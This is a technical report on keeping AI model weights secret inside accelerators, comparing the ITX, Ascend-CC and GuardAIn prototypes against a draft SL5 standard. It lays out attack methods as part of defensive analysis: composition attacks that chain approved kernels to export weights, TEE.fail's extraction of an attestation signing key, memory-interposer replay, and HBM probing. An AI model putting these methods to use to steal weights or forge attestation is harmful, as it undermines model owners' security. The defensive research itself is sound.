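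The prototypes differ in which key encrypts the weights. Ascend-CC and GuardAIn use a session key agreed between the owner and one accelerator, so the owner has to encrypt the model again for each accelerator and each session. With ITX, the owner encrypts the files once under a separate key, then sends each accelerator only that key, protected by the session key. For the model on six accelerators, the owner sends six short messages at each start instead of encrypting a terabyte again.

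Encryption alone would not stop the host from damaging or rearranging the weights. All three prototypes use AES-GCM, a standard cipher that adds a 16-byte tag to each piece of data, and the accelerator rejects any piece whose tag does not match. The host could still swap two intact pieces, so ITX numbers the pieces, which are at most 1 KB each, and raises a security exception if one arrives with an unexpected number. The number and the tag take 32 bytes, or about 3% of a full-sized piece.

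### Why access must end before decryption begins

Steps 4 to 7 follow control SC-8(1) of the draft SL5 standard, in which Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to revoke the host's memory access before decrypting incoming data, and to finish encrypting before restoring access.

If an accelerator decrypted a model before revoking the host's access, the host could copy each block as soon as it became readable and would have almost the whole model by the time decryption finished. Ascend-CC decrypts in place, so each block of plaintext replaces the ciphertext at an address the host has just written to. A model with eight billion parameters takes up 16 GB at two bytes each, and the prototype decrypts at up to 6.1 GB/s, so decryption takes at least 2.6 seconds.

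Revoking access also takes time. In GuardAIn, changing the host's access to a seven-billion-parameter model takes about seven seconds with 4 KB pages. With 1 GB pages, each page takes about 15 microseconds, so the whole model takes well under a millisecond. Page size therefore affects how quickly a model can start. If the accelerator decrypted the weights before revoking the host's access, page size would also affect how long the plaintext stayed exposed.

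The host may also try to interrupt the accelerator between two steps. Ascend-CC therefore makes each step wait for confirmation of the previous one. The memory manager, which runs on a control processor inside the accelerator, removes the host's access and then notifies the task scheduler, which hands out work to the cores. The scheduler starts decryption only after it receives this message. If an interruption prevents the message from arriving, the weights stay encrypted. The scheduler also waits for a record that encryption has succeeded before it signals the memory manager to reopen the output buffer.

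If the accelerator reopened that buffer too early, the host would see the model's outputs in plaintext. This would not directly reveal the weights, but Thiergart and colleagues include outputs among the assets to protect because an adversary could use them to train an imitation of the model. In the Huawei prototypes, each pass outputs a list of scores for the possible next tokens, which can help an imitator more than the chosen token alone.

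The accelerator should probably close its memory before it signs the attestation report. This order gives the model's owner better evidence and has little downside if one model uses the whole chip. An ITX accelerator finishes any outstanding transfers, switches into a protected mode, erases its memory and measures its settings. It then signs a report that covers those settings, so the owner can see that the memory is already closed before releasing any keys. An accelerator running Ascend-CC reports its firmware during the key exchange but closes the memory later, when the host orders it to run the model, so the owner has to trust that the firmware always closes the memory.

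### Access that survives the change

Deleting an entry from a permission table may not end the host's access immediately. A read that the host issued earlier may still be waiting inside the chip, and a cache may hold a copy of the old permission. The accelerator therefore has to clear every cache that could hold the old permission and wait for outstanding transfers to finish before it confirms that the memory is closed to the host. ITX waits for outstanding transfers both when it sets up a protected job and when it ends one.

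The host can also try to regain access by choosing misleading addresses. On an ordinary accelerator, the host decides where the input and output buffers go, so it could place the output buffer on top of the weights. At the end of the run, the accelerator would encrypt that region with the user's key and open it to the host. A malicious user working with the host could then decrypt the weights, even though the accelerator had followed the rule in SC-8(1).

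GuardAIn's memory manager keeps a list of all allocated memory and the direction in which data may move through it, and refuses any output buffer that overlaps memory already in use. The host might ask the accelerator to map the weights' memory back to the host after decryption. In GuardAIn, only the task scheduler on the accelerator can call the functions that change these mappings, and the host can reach the scheduler only by submitting tasks.

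Dhar and colleagues explain that software on the host sets up and manages the accelerator's page table, which translates the addresses programs use into memory locations. The accelerator alone controls a separate table that governs the host's access over PCIe. A reviewer should ask whether the host could change the memory location behind an output buffer's address after the accelerator has approved the buffer. A firewall that checks physical addresses would remove much of this risk.

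A designer can avoid several of these problems by never giving the host access to the memory that will hold the weights. The host would write ciphertext into a small open buffer, and the accelerator would decrypt it into memory that has been closed since startup. ITX similarly uses circuits that decrypt data on its way into closed memory. Decrypting in place needs no extra buffer, which helped on the Ascend chip, where the language models filled over 90% of the 32 GB of HBM. On an accelerator with 192 GB, a 1 GB buffer would use about 0.5% of the memory, so the safer method seems worth the space.

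### Data left behind

LeftoverLocals, the flaw in several companies' GPUs mentioned earlier, shows the risk of not clearing memory between programs. Affected GPUs gave a core's scratchpad to the next program without erasing it, so an attacker's program could read values that another user's model had left there. This broke no access rule, because by then the memory belonged to the attacker's program.

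The same mistake with HBM could expose the weights themselves. Even if a firewall keeps the host out for weeks, the host could read 167 GB of weights when the operator shuts the model down. The accelerator must also erase the scratchpads and the intermediate results it stored for users' conversations. It doesn't need to erase the encrypted files on the host, which are useless without the key.

On Graphcore's ordinary chip, neither of the two resets available to the host clears the memory. Vaswani and colleagues therefore made a reset the only way out of ITX's protected mode and extended it to erase the memory and keys. If a sudden hard reset ends a job, a controller on the board erases the memory before it re-enables the connection to the host.

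GuardAIn erases the weights when the host ends the session. Its paper says that the memory holding them stays locked until someone unloads the model or resets the accelerator, but does not describe what happens to the contents after an unexpected reset. A buyer of a product based on this design should test that case, since a hostile host is likely to cause resets on purpose.

### What the prototypes changed

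ITX required new hardware for Graphcore's GC200, a chip with 1,472 small cores that each have their own on-chip memory, about 900 MB in total. The designers added the protected mode and four encryption circuits, two for each direction of traffic, which process 16 GB/s each. They also put a separate microcontroller on the board as the root of trust. In protected mode, the host cannot access the cores' memory or the registers that configure the chip, and one job has exclusive use of the whole accelerator until it ends.

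The additions take up less than 1% of the chip and leave its cores and memory system unchanged. Graphcore had the chip manufactured, so the measurements come from real hardware, though it was an experimental version on a development board. An attacker with physical access could tap the connection to the separate microcontroller, so Vaswani and colleagues propose moving the root of trust onto the chip.

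Dhar and colleagues added no new circuits for Ascend-CC. All traffic between the host and the Ascend 910A's memory already passes through an SMMU, a unit on the accelerator that translates addresses and can refuse requests, much as an IOMMU does on the host. The researchers changed the firmware so that only the accelerator's control processor can edit the SMMU's tables. Four existing general-purpose cores on the chip do the encryption and decryption. The firmware also blocks debugging commands and checks the order of the model's operations before it decrypts the weights. A vendor whose chip already has suitable parts could therefore adopt most of the design without making a new chip.

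Developers can still use PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, with only small changes to the adapter that connects it to the chip. GuardAIn took about 2,000 lines of code, including the changes to the AI software. That is a modest amount to review, but the code is not public, which the symposium's reviewers said might make the work hard to reproduce. They also said other accelerators might need hardware changes.

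In both Huawei prototypes, the owner encrypts the weights and kernels and can replace the layer names with random strings, but the host can still see how the layers fit together because its software needs this information to prepare the work. A thief gains little from this structure alone, but a developer that considers its architecture secret would need a design like ITX, where the owner compiles the model in advance and sends the whole program encrypted.

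A chip designer outside these groups appears to have pursued a similar idea. *SECURING MACHINE LEARNING MODELS DURING EDGE INFERENCE* (2026), a technical disclosure published in April without a named author, describes an inference chip that decrypts a model with internal secrets and locks its memory so that the host cannot read the plaintext. Users can exchange keys directly with the chip, and the trusted computing base is only the accelerator and its firmware. The design is meant for places such as edge sites, which are small installations outside the main data centers. The abstract gives no measurements and names no product, so the disclosure is evidence that someone is interested in the approach, but not that anyone sells such a chip.

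### What the overhead figures measure

All three papers report small overheads for their larger workloads, but the results depend heavily on the conditions.

| Prototype | Workload | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| ITX | Training ResNet-110, an image classifier | 3% |
| ITX | Training ResNet-20, a smaller image classifier | 58% |
| Ascend-CC | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters, 50-token input | 16% |
| Ascend-CC | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters, 2,000-token input | 0.91% |
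| Ascend-CC | Llama3-ChatQA-1.5, 8 billion parameters, 2,000-token input | 0.028% |
| Ascend-CC | Loading GPT-Neo | 50% to 71% |
| GuardAIn | Training nanoGPT, a language model with 162 million parameters | 0.16% |
| GuardAIn | Training ResNet-152, a larger image classifier | 0.0003% |

The ITX paper's abstract reports an overhead of less than 5%, which holds for the largest of the three models but not for the smallest. For ResNet-110, protection increased the training time from 1,089 to 1,123 seconds. Almost all of the extra time went into programming the encryption circuits, and encrypting the data accounted for only 1.3% of the overhead. Vaswani and colleagues expect the setup time to become negligible when training takes days or weeks. That is plausible, since the smallest model had the highest relative overhead because its training involved so little other work.

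Ascend-CC's figures of 0.91% and 0.028% both come from processing one query at a time, with an input of about 2,000 tokens, and exclude the time needed to load the model. With GPT-Neo, the overhead rose to 2.6% at 1,000 tokens and 13.7% at 100. Shorter inputs have a higher overhead because the amount of data to encrypt grows in proportion to input length, while the model's computation grows faster. A question to a chatbot can easily be shorter than 512 tokens, though Dhar and colleagues consider inputs below that length impractical in real applications.

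The larger models had lower overhead at every length. Overhead generally stayed below 0.1% for Meta's open Llama models, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters in these tests.

Generating an answer may add more overhead than these single runs did, because a language model produces one token at a time. If the accelerator encrypts a result and reopens a buffer for each token, it repeats the fixed overhead hundreds of times per answer. By a rough estimate, the slowdown could still be small for a large model. Dhar and colleagues put the encryption time for a batch of data at around 100 microseconds. An accelerator that reads 167 GB of weights from HBM at 5 TB/s for every token needs about 33 milliseconds per token, so another 100 microseconds would add 0.3%. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token would run faster, so the relative overhead would be higher.

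Protection added about 0.17 seconds to GPT-Neo's loading time, which is normally about a quarter of a second. Larger models take longer because the accelerator has to decrypt every byte. The prototype is fastest when it processes 1 KB at a time, reaching 6.1 GB/s, and at that speed 167 GB of weights takes 27 seconds. With larger pieces, the speed falls to about 1.6 GB/s and the same weights take 104 seconds. ITX's two incoming encryption circuits could together process them in about 5 seconds. Even 104 seconds would matter little for a server that loads a model once and runs it for weeks.

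### From one chip to a frontier model

The largest language model in these tests has 13 billion parameters, one seventy-seventh as many as the one-trillion-parameter example. Dhar and colleagues argue that running larger models is mainly a matter of engineering, and that the relative overhead should fall because larger models spend more time computing. This is probably true of the work on each chip. ITX offers less evidence about larger models because its GC200 chips have so little memory. At one byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would need more than 1,100 of them just to hold its weights.

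Running a frontier model is harder because it has to use many accelerators together. All three prototypes ran on a single accelerator, and none measured encrypted traffic between chips. The Ascend 910A's links to other accelerators carry data at 480 gigabits per second (60 GB/s), about ten times as fast as its general-purpose cores can encrypt it. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a model across chips would require dedicated encryption hardware. Their firmware approach can run independent copies of a model on several chips, but this does not help when a model is too large for one chip.

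The procedure is also more complicated when a model is split across several accelerators. With six, the owner has to verify all of them before releasing the complete set of weights, and each accelerator needs the identities of the five others it may communicate with. If one resets, the others still hold weights but cannot complete a query. A specification should define whether they keep their memory closed while the sixth reloads or erase everything and start again. Keeping it closed saves time and need not weaken the protection, provided the reset accelerator passes attestation before the others send it any data.

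Commercial servers usually process queries from many users at once, whereas the Ascend-CC tests processed one query at a time. According to the paper, larger batches increase the overhead by a small fraction. GuardAIn does not support several users on one chip, because a malicious model provider could work with one user to copy another user's data. This restriction matters less if the aim is only to protect the weights. A developer could collect queries on a trusted gateway and send them to the accelerator as one stream under one key, although users would have to trust the gateway with their data.

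There is less evidence on training than on inference. ITX trained small image classifiers, and GuardAIn added nanoGPT. To protect training, GuardAIn combines the three phases of each step (running the model, calculating the corrections and updating the weights) into one program that the owner compiles in advance. This may be difficult for researchers who often change their training code.

Long training runs also need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved so that training can resume after a failure. ITX's design encrypts each checkpoint before it leaves the chip, but the prototype could not yet resume from one. The design also does not guarantee that the host returns the latest checkpoint, so a hostile host could supply an older one and undo days of training without reading the weights.

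Frequent weight updates would be the most demanding case for the loading procedure. The prototypes load a model once and then run it many times, but in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, the accelerators that generate the attempts may need new weights every few minutes. Decrypting 167 GB every five minutes would take 9% of the time at Ascend-CC's best speed and less than 2% with ITX's circuits. The accelerator could also decrypt the new weights in the background while running the old ones, but it would then need enough closed memory for both copies.

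Small updates should be easier. An adapter, a set of extra weights that adjusts a model for a particular task, might be 100 MB and could arrive through the same kind of buffer as a query. Decrypting it at 6.1 GB/s would take 0.02 seconds. The accelerator would still have to verify that the update came from the owner of the weights, because a user's key should allow queries but not changes to the model.

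## Stopping approved code from copying the weights out

A memory firewall can keep the host out of HBM, but it has to let the model's own kernels read the weights and write results where the host can fetch them. On most accelerators, the host's software decides which kernels run, in what order and on which addresses. A hostile host might use that control to make those kernels output the weights as if they were results, without breaking any of the firewall's rules.

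Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack because it combines individually authorised operations into a channel that carries data out. They say in their draft standard that current implementations have no mechanism to prevent it.

### A two-step example

Suppose an accelerator's memory has three blocks. Block W holds four protected numbers (3, 1, 4 and 2) that stand in for the weights. Block S is closed working space. Block R holds results, which the host may collect once the accelerator has encrypted them for the user.

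The accelerator has two approved kernels for moving data. "Copy" duplicates the contents of one block in another, which AI programs do all the time. "Export" encrypts block R with the user's key and gives the host access to it. A normal run computes an answer in S, copies S to R and exports R. If the host changes one address so that the kernel copies from W instead of S, the export contains the weights 3, 1, 4 and 2 instead of the answer.

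Both kernels worked as their reviewers intended. Encrypting the result does not help if the attacker is also a user, and almost anyone can become a user of a public service. GuardAIn's ban on overlapping buffers does not apply, because R and W are separate blocks.

Dhar and colleagues use a matrix multiplication with three tasks to illustrate the general problem. The accelerator copies two matrices in, multiplies them and copies the product out. The driver on the host writes these tasks into a queue, so a hostile driver can add, remove or reorder them. It can also change the address where a task's code begins, so that a different kernel runs.

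Reviewers cannot check every combination of approved kernels. A library of 200 kernels allows 200¹⁰ sequences of ten steps, or about 10²³, even before counting different memory addresses. A defence has to restrict which sequences can run, or make the kernels so large that few sequences remain.

### Signing every kernel

Control SI-7(15) of the draft SL5 standard requires the accelerator to check a cryptographic signature on all code, including kernels and firmware, before running it. The standard does not specify who signs the code. The organisation that owns the weights is the natural choice, because the chip's manufacturer cannot know which programs that organisation intends to run.

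Signing stops the simplest theft, in which an intruder loads a kernel written to copy the weights. It does not stop the two-step example, where both kernels have valid signatures. Signing a general-purpose copy kernel approves it for every use the host can find. Thiergart and colleagues therefore separately require that a compromised host be unable to exploit approved workloads to extract confidential information.

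The loss of flexibility depends on how often the code changes. AI software often generates kernels at run time to suit the size of the data, and the accelerator would reject each new one until somebody signed it. A team that serves one fixed model can compile and sign its kernels in advance, but a researcher who rewrites a kernel several times a day would have to wait for each approval. An automatic service that signed whatever researchers submitted would remove the delay, but an intruder with a researcher's account could then get a malicious kernel signed.

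The accelerator itself also has to enforce the check. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host processor's TEE to enforce it and to isolate memory.

### Checking the order of tasks

In Dhar and colleagues' Ascend-CC, the firmware checks the whole sequence of tasks before a model runs. The GuardAIn paper describes the procedure in detail. The procedure uses message authentication codes, short values that only someone with the secret key can compute and that change if the data changes. The model's owner and the user each share a separate key with the accelerator.

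1. The owner computes a code for each kernel, then another code over the ordered list of those codes. The owner sends this sequence code to the user.
2. The host loads the encrypted kernels and tells the user the address where each one starts. With the user's own key, the user computes one code for the list of addresses and one for the owner's sequence code.
3. The host orders the run. The accelerator then closes its memory and the task queue, so the host can no longer change the tasks.
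4. The task scheduler collects the start address from every queued task and compares the list with the user's code. If they differ, it aborts.
5. A general-purpose core on the chip decrypts and checks the kernel at each address, then recomputes the code for the whole sequence. It decrypts the weights only if this code matches too.

Adding, removing or reordering a task changes the list, so the check fails. The procedure should also work when a malicious user colludes with the host. They could approve any list of addresses, but they could not compute the code for a new sequence of kernels, because doing so requires the owner's key.

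The codes may not cover every address in a task. The host's software also supplies the addresses of each task's input data and working space, but the published steps mention authenticating only the kernels and their start addresses. In the two-step example, changing one data address was enough to let the weights be copied out. A specification should therefore require the approved sequence to fix the source, destination and size of the data for every task. The source and destination could be given relative to the start of the model, since absolute addresses may change with each load.

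Even a complete check of the kernel sequence does not rule out faults inside the kernels. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in an approved kernel could let an attacker copy part of the model into the output, but they treat this as outside their design's scope.

Sequence checking also limits how people can program the accelerator. AI software can send tasks in graph mode, where the accelerator receives the whole list at once, or in eager mode, where each task is sent as soon as it is ready. Eager mode lets a programmer look at an intermediate result before deciding what to run next, so it is incompatible with a check that needs the complete list before the run begins.

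Inference also varies, though less. In the GuardAIn tests with GPT-Neo, the software padded shorter inputs to the model's full length of about 2,000 tokens, which wastes computing time on short questions. An operator could instead approve a separate sequence for each combination of, say, 16 input lengths and 8 batch sizes. These 128 sequences are few enough for a compiler to generate and an automatic tool to check.

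Dhar and colleagues, who designed GuardAIn, compare it with 13 earlier systems, including NVIDIA's H100, and list it as the only one that attests to a sequence of tasks. One of the others, a GPU design called Graviton, attests to single tasks. *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 51 designs for accelerator TEEs, concluded that most lack essential support for ensuring that attestation is correct. Only 12 of the designs had public source code, so outsiders would struggle to test most of them.

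Graphcore's ITX gets a similar result because the host never assembles the precompiled program from parts. Dhar and colleagues object that compiling everything in advance rules out interactive AI software. Their objection also partly applies to GuardAIn, because it needs the full sequence before it decrypts the weights.

### Fusing the workload into a few kernels

An ordinary AI program runs many small kernels, each of which reads its inputs from HBM and writes its results back. Programmers often fuse several kernels into one to reduce these reads and writes. A fused kernel might take a user's tokens, run them through several layers of the model and write out only the final result. The host can start the fused kernel but cannot insert a step in the middle or redirect an intermediate result.

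Fusing kernels leaves few enough combinations to review. Three approved kernels, instead of 200, can form only 27 sequences of three steps. Reviewers still have to check those 27, and the SL5 draft requires that fused kernels leak nothing "individually or through composition". Each kernel should also have fixed limits on the addresses it accepts, or the host could give it the weights' address as its input.

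Thiergart and colleagues consider the approach promising because it does not require the chip vendor's cooperation, although it may be harder for the organisation to implement. In practice, it only partly removes that dependence. A laboratory can write and verify fused kernels by itself, but they protect nothing if the host can load a different kernel. Something on the accelerator has to reject all other code, and if the chip lacks that function, usually only the vendor can add it. With fusion, however, the vendor does not have to build a sequence checker into the firmware.

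A large kernel is hard to engineer. It has to fit its working data into the chip's limited scratchpads or manage HBM itself. Programmers have to tune it for each type of accelerator, and a change to one layer means verifying the whole kernel again. A model split across six accelerators also exchanges data in the middle of its computation, so programmers have to either build that communication into the kernel or divide the kernel at each exchange.

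### What a verifier would have to prove

Information-flow analysis traces where data can travel through a program. One form, taint tracking, labels sensitive data and everything computed from it. Dhar and colleagues suggest combining this analysis with ownership tags on memory pages, so that several people could safely share one model. They did not build this, and it would require moving control of the accelerator's page table from the host to the chip.

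Taint tracking suits that purpose because one user's data should never affect another user's answer. It is harder to apply to weights because every answer depends on them. Every answer would therefore carry the label, and a rule against releasing labelled data would block every answer. A verifier needs a narrower claim to check, for example that only the model's final calculation can write to the output buffer and that each run releases a fixed number of bytes.

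The fewer bytes each run releases, the longer it takes to copy the weights out. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per score, GuardAIn's list of next-token scores comes to 256 KB per run. If a flawed kernel let an attacker fill this buffer with weights, copying a terabyte would take about 3.9 million runs, or about six and a half minutes on a server that completes 10,000 runs a second. If the accelerator chose the token itself and released only a four-byte number, the same theft would take 250 billion runs, or about 289 days. Choosing the token on the accelerator adds little overhead, so it is a sensible precaution even where reviewers trust the kernels.

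Honeycomb, a 2023 design for AMD GPUs, automatically verifies accelerator code through static validation, analysing a program without running it. It relies on AMD's processor TEE, and Wang and colleagues class it among the designs that control the accelerator from the processor's side. A laboratory that wants to keep the host out of the trusted computing base could run such a validator on a separate machine and sign only the kernels that pass. This would combine well with fusion, although proving that a kernel writes only a legitimate answer to the output is harder than proving that it stays within its memory limits.

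### How the workloads differ

An appendix to the SL5 draft leaves open whether sequence checks and kernel fusion are feasible for the four kinds of work that need direct access to the weights. These kinds of work strain the two defences in different ways.

| Workload | What changes between runs | What must leave the accelerator | Likely approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Input lengths and batch sizes | Tokens | Fused kernels or a limited set of approved sequences |
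| Training | Model design and training code | Checkpoints | One compiled program per experiment |
| Fine-tuning | Data and settings, less often code | Adapters or new weights | Reuse of an approved training program |
| Interpretability research | The questions and the code, often daily | Internal values, sometimes in large amounts | Signed general tools, with raw results kept in the Weight Enclave |

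Inference is the most promising place to start, because a stable model can run the same few programs for weeks and each result is tiny compared with the weights. Training is harder to protect because it has to export the entire model whenever it saves a checkpoint. Encrypting the checkpoint makes the export safe only if the accelerator always uses the owner's key. Otherwise, the host could mount another composition attack by combining the approved checkpoint kernel with a user's key. The signed program should therefore specify the key as well as the kernels.

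Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a narrower task, can often use the same code and change only the data. Securing it is harder when customers want to supply their own training code.

Interpretability research studies a model's internal calculations to find out how it reaches its answers. Researchers need to read intermediate values, and sometimes the weights themselves, using code they may have written the same day. A strict approval process would slow them badly, but a general tool for exporting internal values is close to what a thief would want. The practical solution is probably to let researchers run flexible tools inside the Weight Enclave and release only reviewed summaries, with the cap on outbound traffic as a backstop.

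### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who only wants a model's abilities may not need its weights. In distillation, a developer collects many of a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. The new model is not an exact copy, and the developer has to pay for the answers and the training. No memory rule can prevent distillation, because each answer is output the model was supposed to give.

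Dhar and colleagues treat theft by query as a separate problem from the one GuardAIn addresses. They suggest that a model's owner could add noise to inputs or refuse requests after a certain number of queries. Both measures make the service worse for honest users, and an attacker could spread queries over many accounts. The owner can still use GuardAIn's sequence check to confirm that the host has not removed those measures from the program.

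## Physical attacks and the encryption of high-bandwidth memory

A memory firewall can only block requests that reach it. An attacker who probes the wires between the accelerator and its memory makes no request and records the signals that carry the weights. Stopping an attacker with physical access requires other protections, each of which covers only part of the problem.

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
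|---|---|---|
| Access rules (the firewall) | Reads and writes through the chip's interfaces | Signals recorded from the wires |
| Encryption of HBM | Reading the weights from the memory stacks or their wiring | Changes to the data, and plaintext inside the compute cores |
| Integrity checks | Altered data and, with a counter, old data put back | Reading |
| Encrypted links between chips | Tapping or altering traffic between accelerators | Anything inside either chip |
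| Tamper detection with erasure | Opening the hardware while it holds the weights | Attacks the sensors miss, and changes made before they were switched on |

To check integrity, the accelerator stores a tag with each block of data in HBM, like the tags that protect the weights during loading. An attacker could still put back an old block together with its old tag, so a full defence also keeps a counter that goes up with every write and uses it to compute the tag.

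### Cheap attacks on processor memory

The memory of an ordinary server sits on removable modules. An attacker can put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket and record all the data that passes between them. Processor TEEs encrypt what they write to this memory, so the interposer captures only ciphertext. In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that broke the TEEs' protection anyway.

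Researchers at KU Leuven built the Battering RAM module for less than 50 euros. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, they recorded ciphertext from a protected program and replayed it into their own program, where the processor decrypted it. On AMD's processors, they replayed the encrypted fingerprint of a legitimate virtual machine while starting an altered one, and the security processor attested that the altered machine was genuine. A freshness counter would have detected the replayed data, but server processors no longer included one.

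The Battering RAM and WireTap attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of server memory. Keysight noted on October 22, 2025, that they did not directly apply to the newer DDR5 or to TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. Six days later, Intel published its response to TEE.fail, an attack that worked on both DDR5 and TDX.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) describes an interposer that a hobbyist can build for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The *TEE.fail* equipment could monitor only one of at least 16 memory channels, so the researchers altered the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. The attack therefore requires control of the host's software as well as physical access to the machine.

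The processors' encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value at an address without decrypting it. Chuang and colleagues used this against the Intel program that certifies a machine's attestation keys. To sign something, the program generates a secret number and processes it a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a small table in memory for each group of bits. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the program filled the table, then matched the later reads to those entries. With a table of 16 entries, for example, each read would reveal four bits, and 64 reads would reveal a 256-bit number. Anyone who knows that number can calculate the signing key from the signature.

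With that key, the researchers could sign attestation reports for machines that had no protection. The computer they took it from was fully updated and had Intel's fully trusted status, so a weight owner who required fully updated machines would not have detected the attack. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation for confidential computing while running the workload outside any TEE, by presenting a report from an accelerator in a different computer as their own.

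Intel repeated in its security announcement about *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025) that its protections do not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD takes the same position, according to Chuang and colleagues. They add that Intel has indicated it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors through a microcode update, so Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

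The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that runs its own well-guarded building, but much less helpful to a developer that rents computing power and uses a TEE to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain projects that rely on TEEs have responded by checking where a machine is, or by listing the individual processors they accept. An owner of weights could similarly record each accelerator's identity key at installation and release weights only to devices on the list, so that an attacker could use a stolen key only to imitate a listed machine.

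### How an accelerator inherits the weakness

Several NVIDIA engineers explained in ACM Queue that the H100's confidential computing relies on a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor. The owner sends the weights to that virtual machine, which passes them to the accelerator. If an attacker can forge the virtual machine's attestation, the owner sends the weights to an ordinary computer, where the attacker can read them even if the accelerator's firewall works perfectly.

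A genuine virtual machine is also vulnerable, because it keeps its secrets in the server's memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted one application's private key from its enclave. A similar attack on the key exchange between a virtual machine and its accelerator might let an attacker decrypt the weights as they cross the PCIe link.

An attacker who watches the host's memory bus learns nothing useful against a design like Graphcore's ITX, because the host only ever holds ciphertext. Presenting another device's attestation report would also fail, because the attacker lacks the secret that matches that report's half of the key exchange. Such designs are in the minority, since Wang and colleagues found that 42 of the 51 designs in their survey depend on a processor TEE.

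### Whether anyone can probe HBM

HBM has no socket into which an attacker could slip a circuit board. The memory stacks sit beside the compute chip inside one package, on a slice of silicon that carries the wires between them. (Engineers call this slice an interposer too, but it has nothing to do with the attackers' device.)

*SALSy* (2023), a paper on secure chip layout, describes how an attacker can probe a chip by touching fine needles to the metal wiring on its front, or by removing the packaging and going in from the back. In an AI accelerator, the memory wiring lies beneath the chips, and a cooling plate covers the top. The attacker would have to get past the plate and the chips while the accelerator kept running, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off.

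The number of wires is another obstacle. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data wires, so an accelerator with eight stacks has 8,192. A tap on one wire would capture about 20 MB of the 167 GB of weights on each accelerator in the trillion-parameter example. However, the accelerator rereads the same weights for every token, so an attacker with a movable probe could in principle collect the rest one wire at a time. Recording the data fast enough is therefore less difficult than reaching thousands of buried wires without breaking the package.

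No published experiment appears to have read data out of working HBM in this way. The nearest evidence comes from *Spying Across Chiplets* (Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues, 2026), which studied packages that combine several small chips, or chiplets. A chiplet designed for wireless communication was able to pick up signals from a neighbouring chiplet, and these contained information correlated with the neighbour's activity. This shows that chips in one package can leak information to each other, but copying 167 GB of data would take far more than a correlation with activity. The technique seems more threatening to an encryption key, which is only 16 to 32 bytes long.

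Wang and colleagues rate the physical threat to unencrypted stacked memory as minimal, though they consider memory chips mounted separately on the accelerator's board vulnerable to probing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Confidential Computing To Secure AI Workloads* likewise calls direct probing of HBM impractical. Both are judgements rather than test results. Probing HBM is probably impractical for criminals and academic groups, but a state that could do it would have no reason to disclose it. The price of a memory-bus attack has also fallen from $170,000 to under $1,000, which is a reason to be careful about calling an attack impractical.

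Thiergart and colleagues assume a state attacker and reach a different conclusion. Control SR-9 of their draft SL5 standard requires tamper protection everywhere that confidential data exists in plaintext, including the compute cores as well as the root of trust. It leaves the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment, so it does not strictly require HBM encryption. A vendor could either encrypt the memory, so that it holds no plaintext, or build sensors that detect someone opening the package, but the compute cores would need physical protection in both cases.

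Encryption may be easier to justify as a defense against untrusted suppliers than as a defense against probes. Separate companies often make the memory stacks and the compute chip, and another may assemble the package. A memory stack altered at the factory would receive all the weights, so an attacker would not need a probe. If the compute chip encrypts everything it writes to memory, the memory manufacturer never handles plaintext and is no longer part of the trusted computing base, at least for secrecy.

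Encryption can also protect data that a job leaves in memory, which is why Semiconductor Engineering recommends it despite dismissing the probing threat. If each job has its own key, deleting that key makes all the job's leftover data unreadable.

HBM encryption adds little to a working firewall if the operator is mainly worried about remote intruders and administrators. It seems worth including in a new chip intended for SL5, provided the overhead is tolerable.

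### What encrypting HBM would cost

AES, the usual cipher, works on blocks of 16 bytes. An accelerator that moves 8 TB/s to and from HBM needs 8 × 10¹² ÷ 16 = 5 × 10¹¹ block operations a second. An engine that finishes one block per cycle at 2 GHz handles 2 × 10⁹ a second, so the chip needs 250 engines. To finish a block every cycle, each engine needs a separate circuit for each of the cipher's 10 to 14 rounds, for a total of 2,500 to 3,500 round circuits.

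These engines also use power. At 8 TB/s, the memory moves 64 trillion bits a second, so every picojoule used to encrypt a bit adds 64 watts. Delay is easier to limit because, in counter mode, the engine encrypts the block's address and counter while the memory fetches the data, then combines the result with the data in one quick step.

Integrity checks take up more storage than encryption. An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data adds 8 ÷ 64 = 12.5%. On an accelerator with 192 GB of HBM, that leaves about 171 GB for data. The example's 167 GB of weights would still fit, but with only 4 GB left for users' conversations. The conventional layout that Wang and colleagues describe also has an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes, which would reduce the usable memory to 154 GB. The operator would then need at least seven accelerators instead of six.

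Tags and counters also use bandwidth. If the accelerator fetched a tag from HBM with every 64-byte block, at most 7.1 of its 8 TB/s would carry data.

This layout comes from processors, which access memory in pieces of 64 bytes. Accelerators read blocks of kilobytes or megabytes, and 11 of the designs in Wang and colleagues' survey take advantage of this. One 8-byte tag for every 4 KB adds only 0.2% to storage, although the accelerator has to read all 4 KB before it can verify any of it. Because weights do not change during inference, a single on-chip counter for the whole model would replace billions of separate ones.

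A fresh key for each load would also prevent most of what TEE.fail exploited. The attack depended on observing values that recurred at the same address under the same key, and the accelerator writes each weight only once per load. Intermediate results change constantly, so they still need counters. The chip's own keys should never go into HBM.

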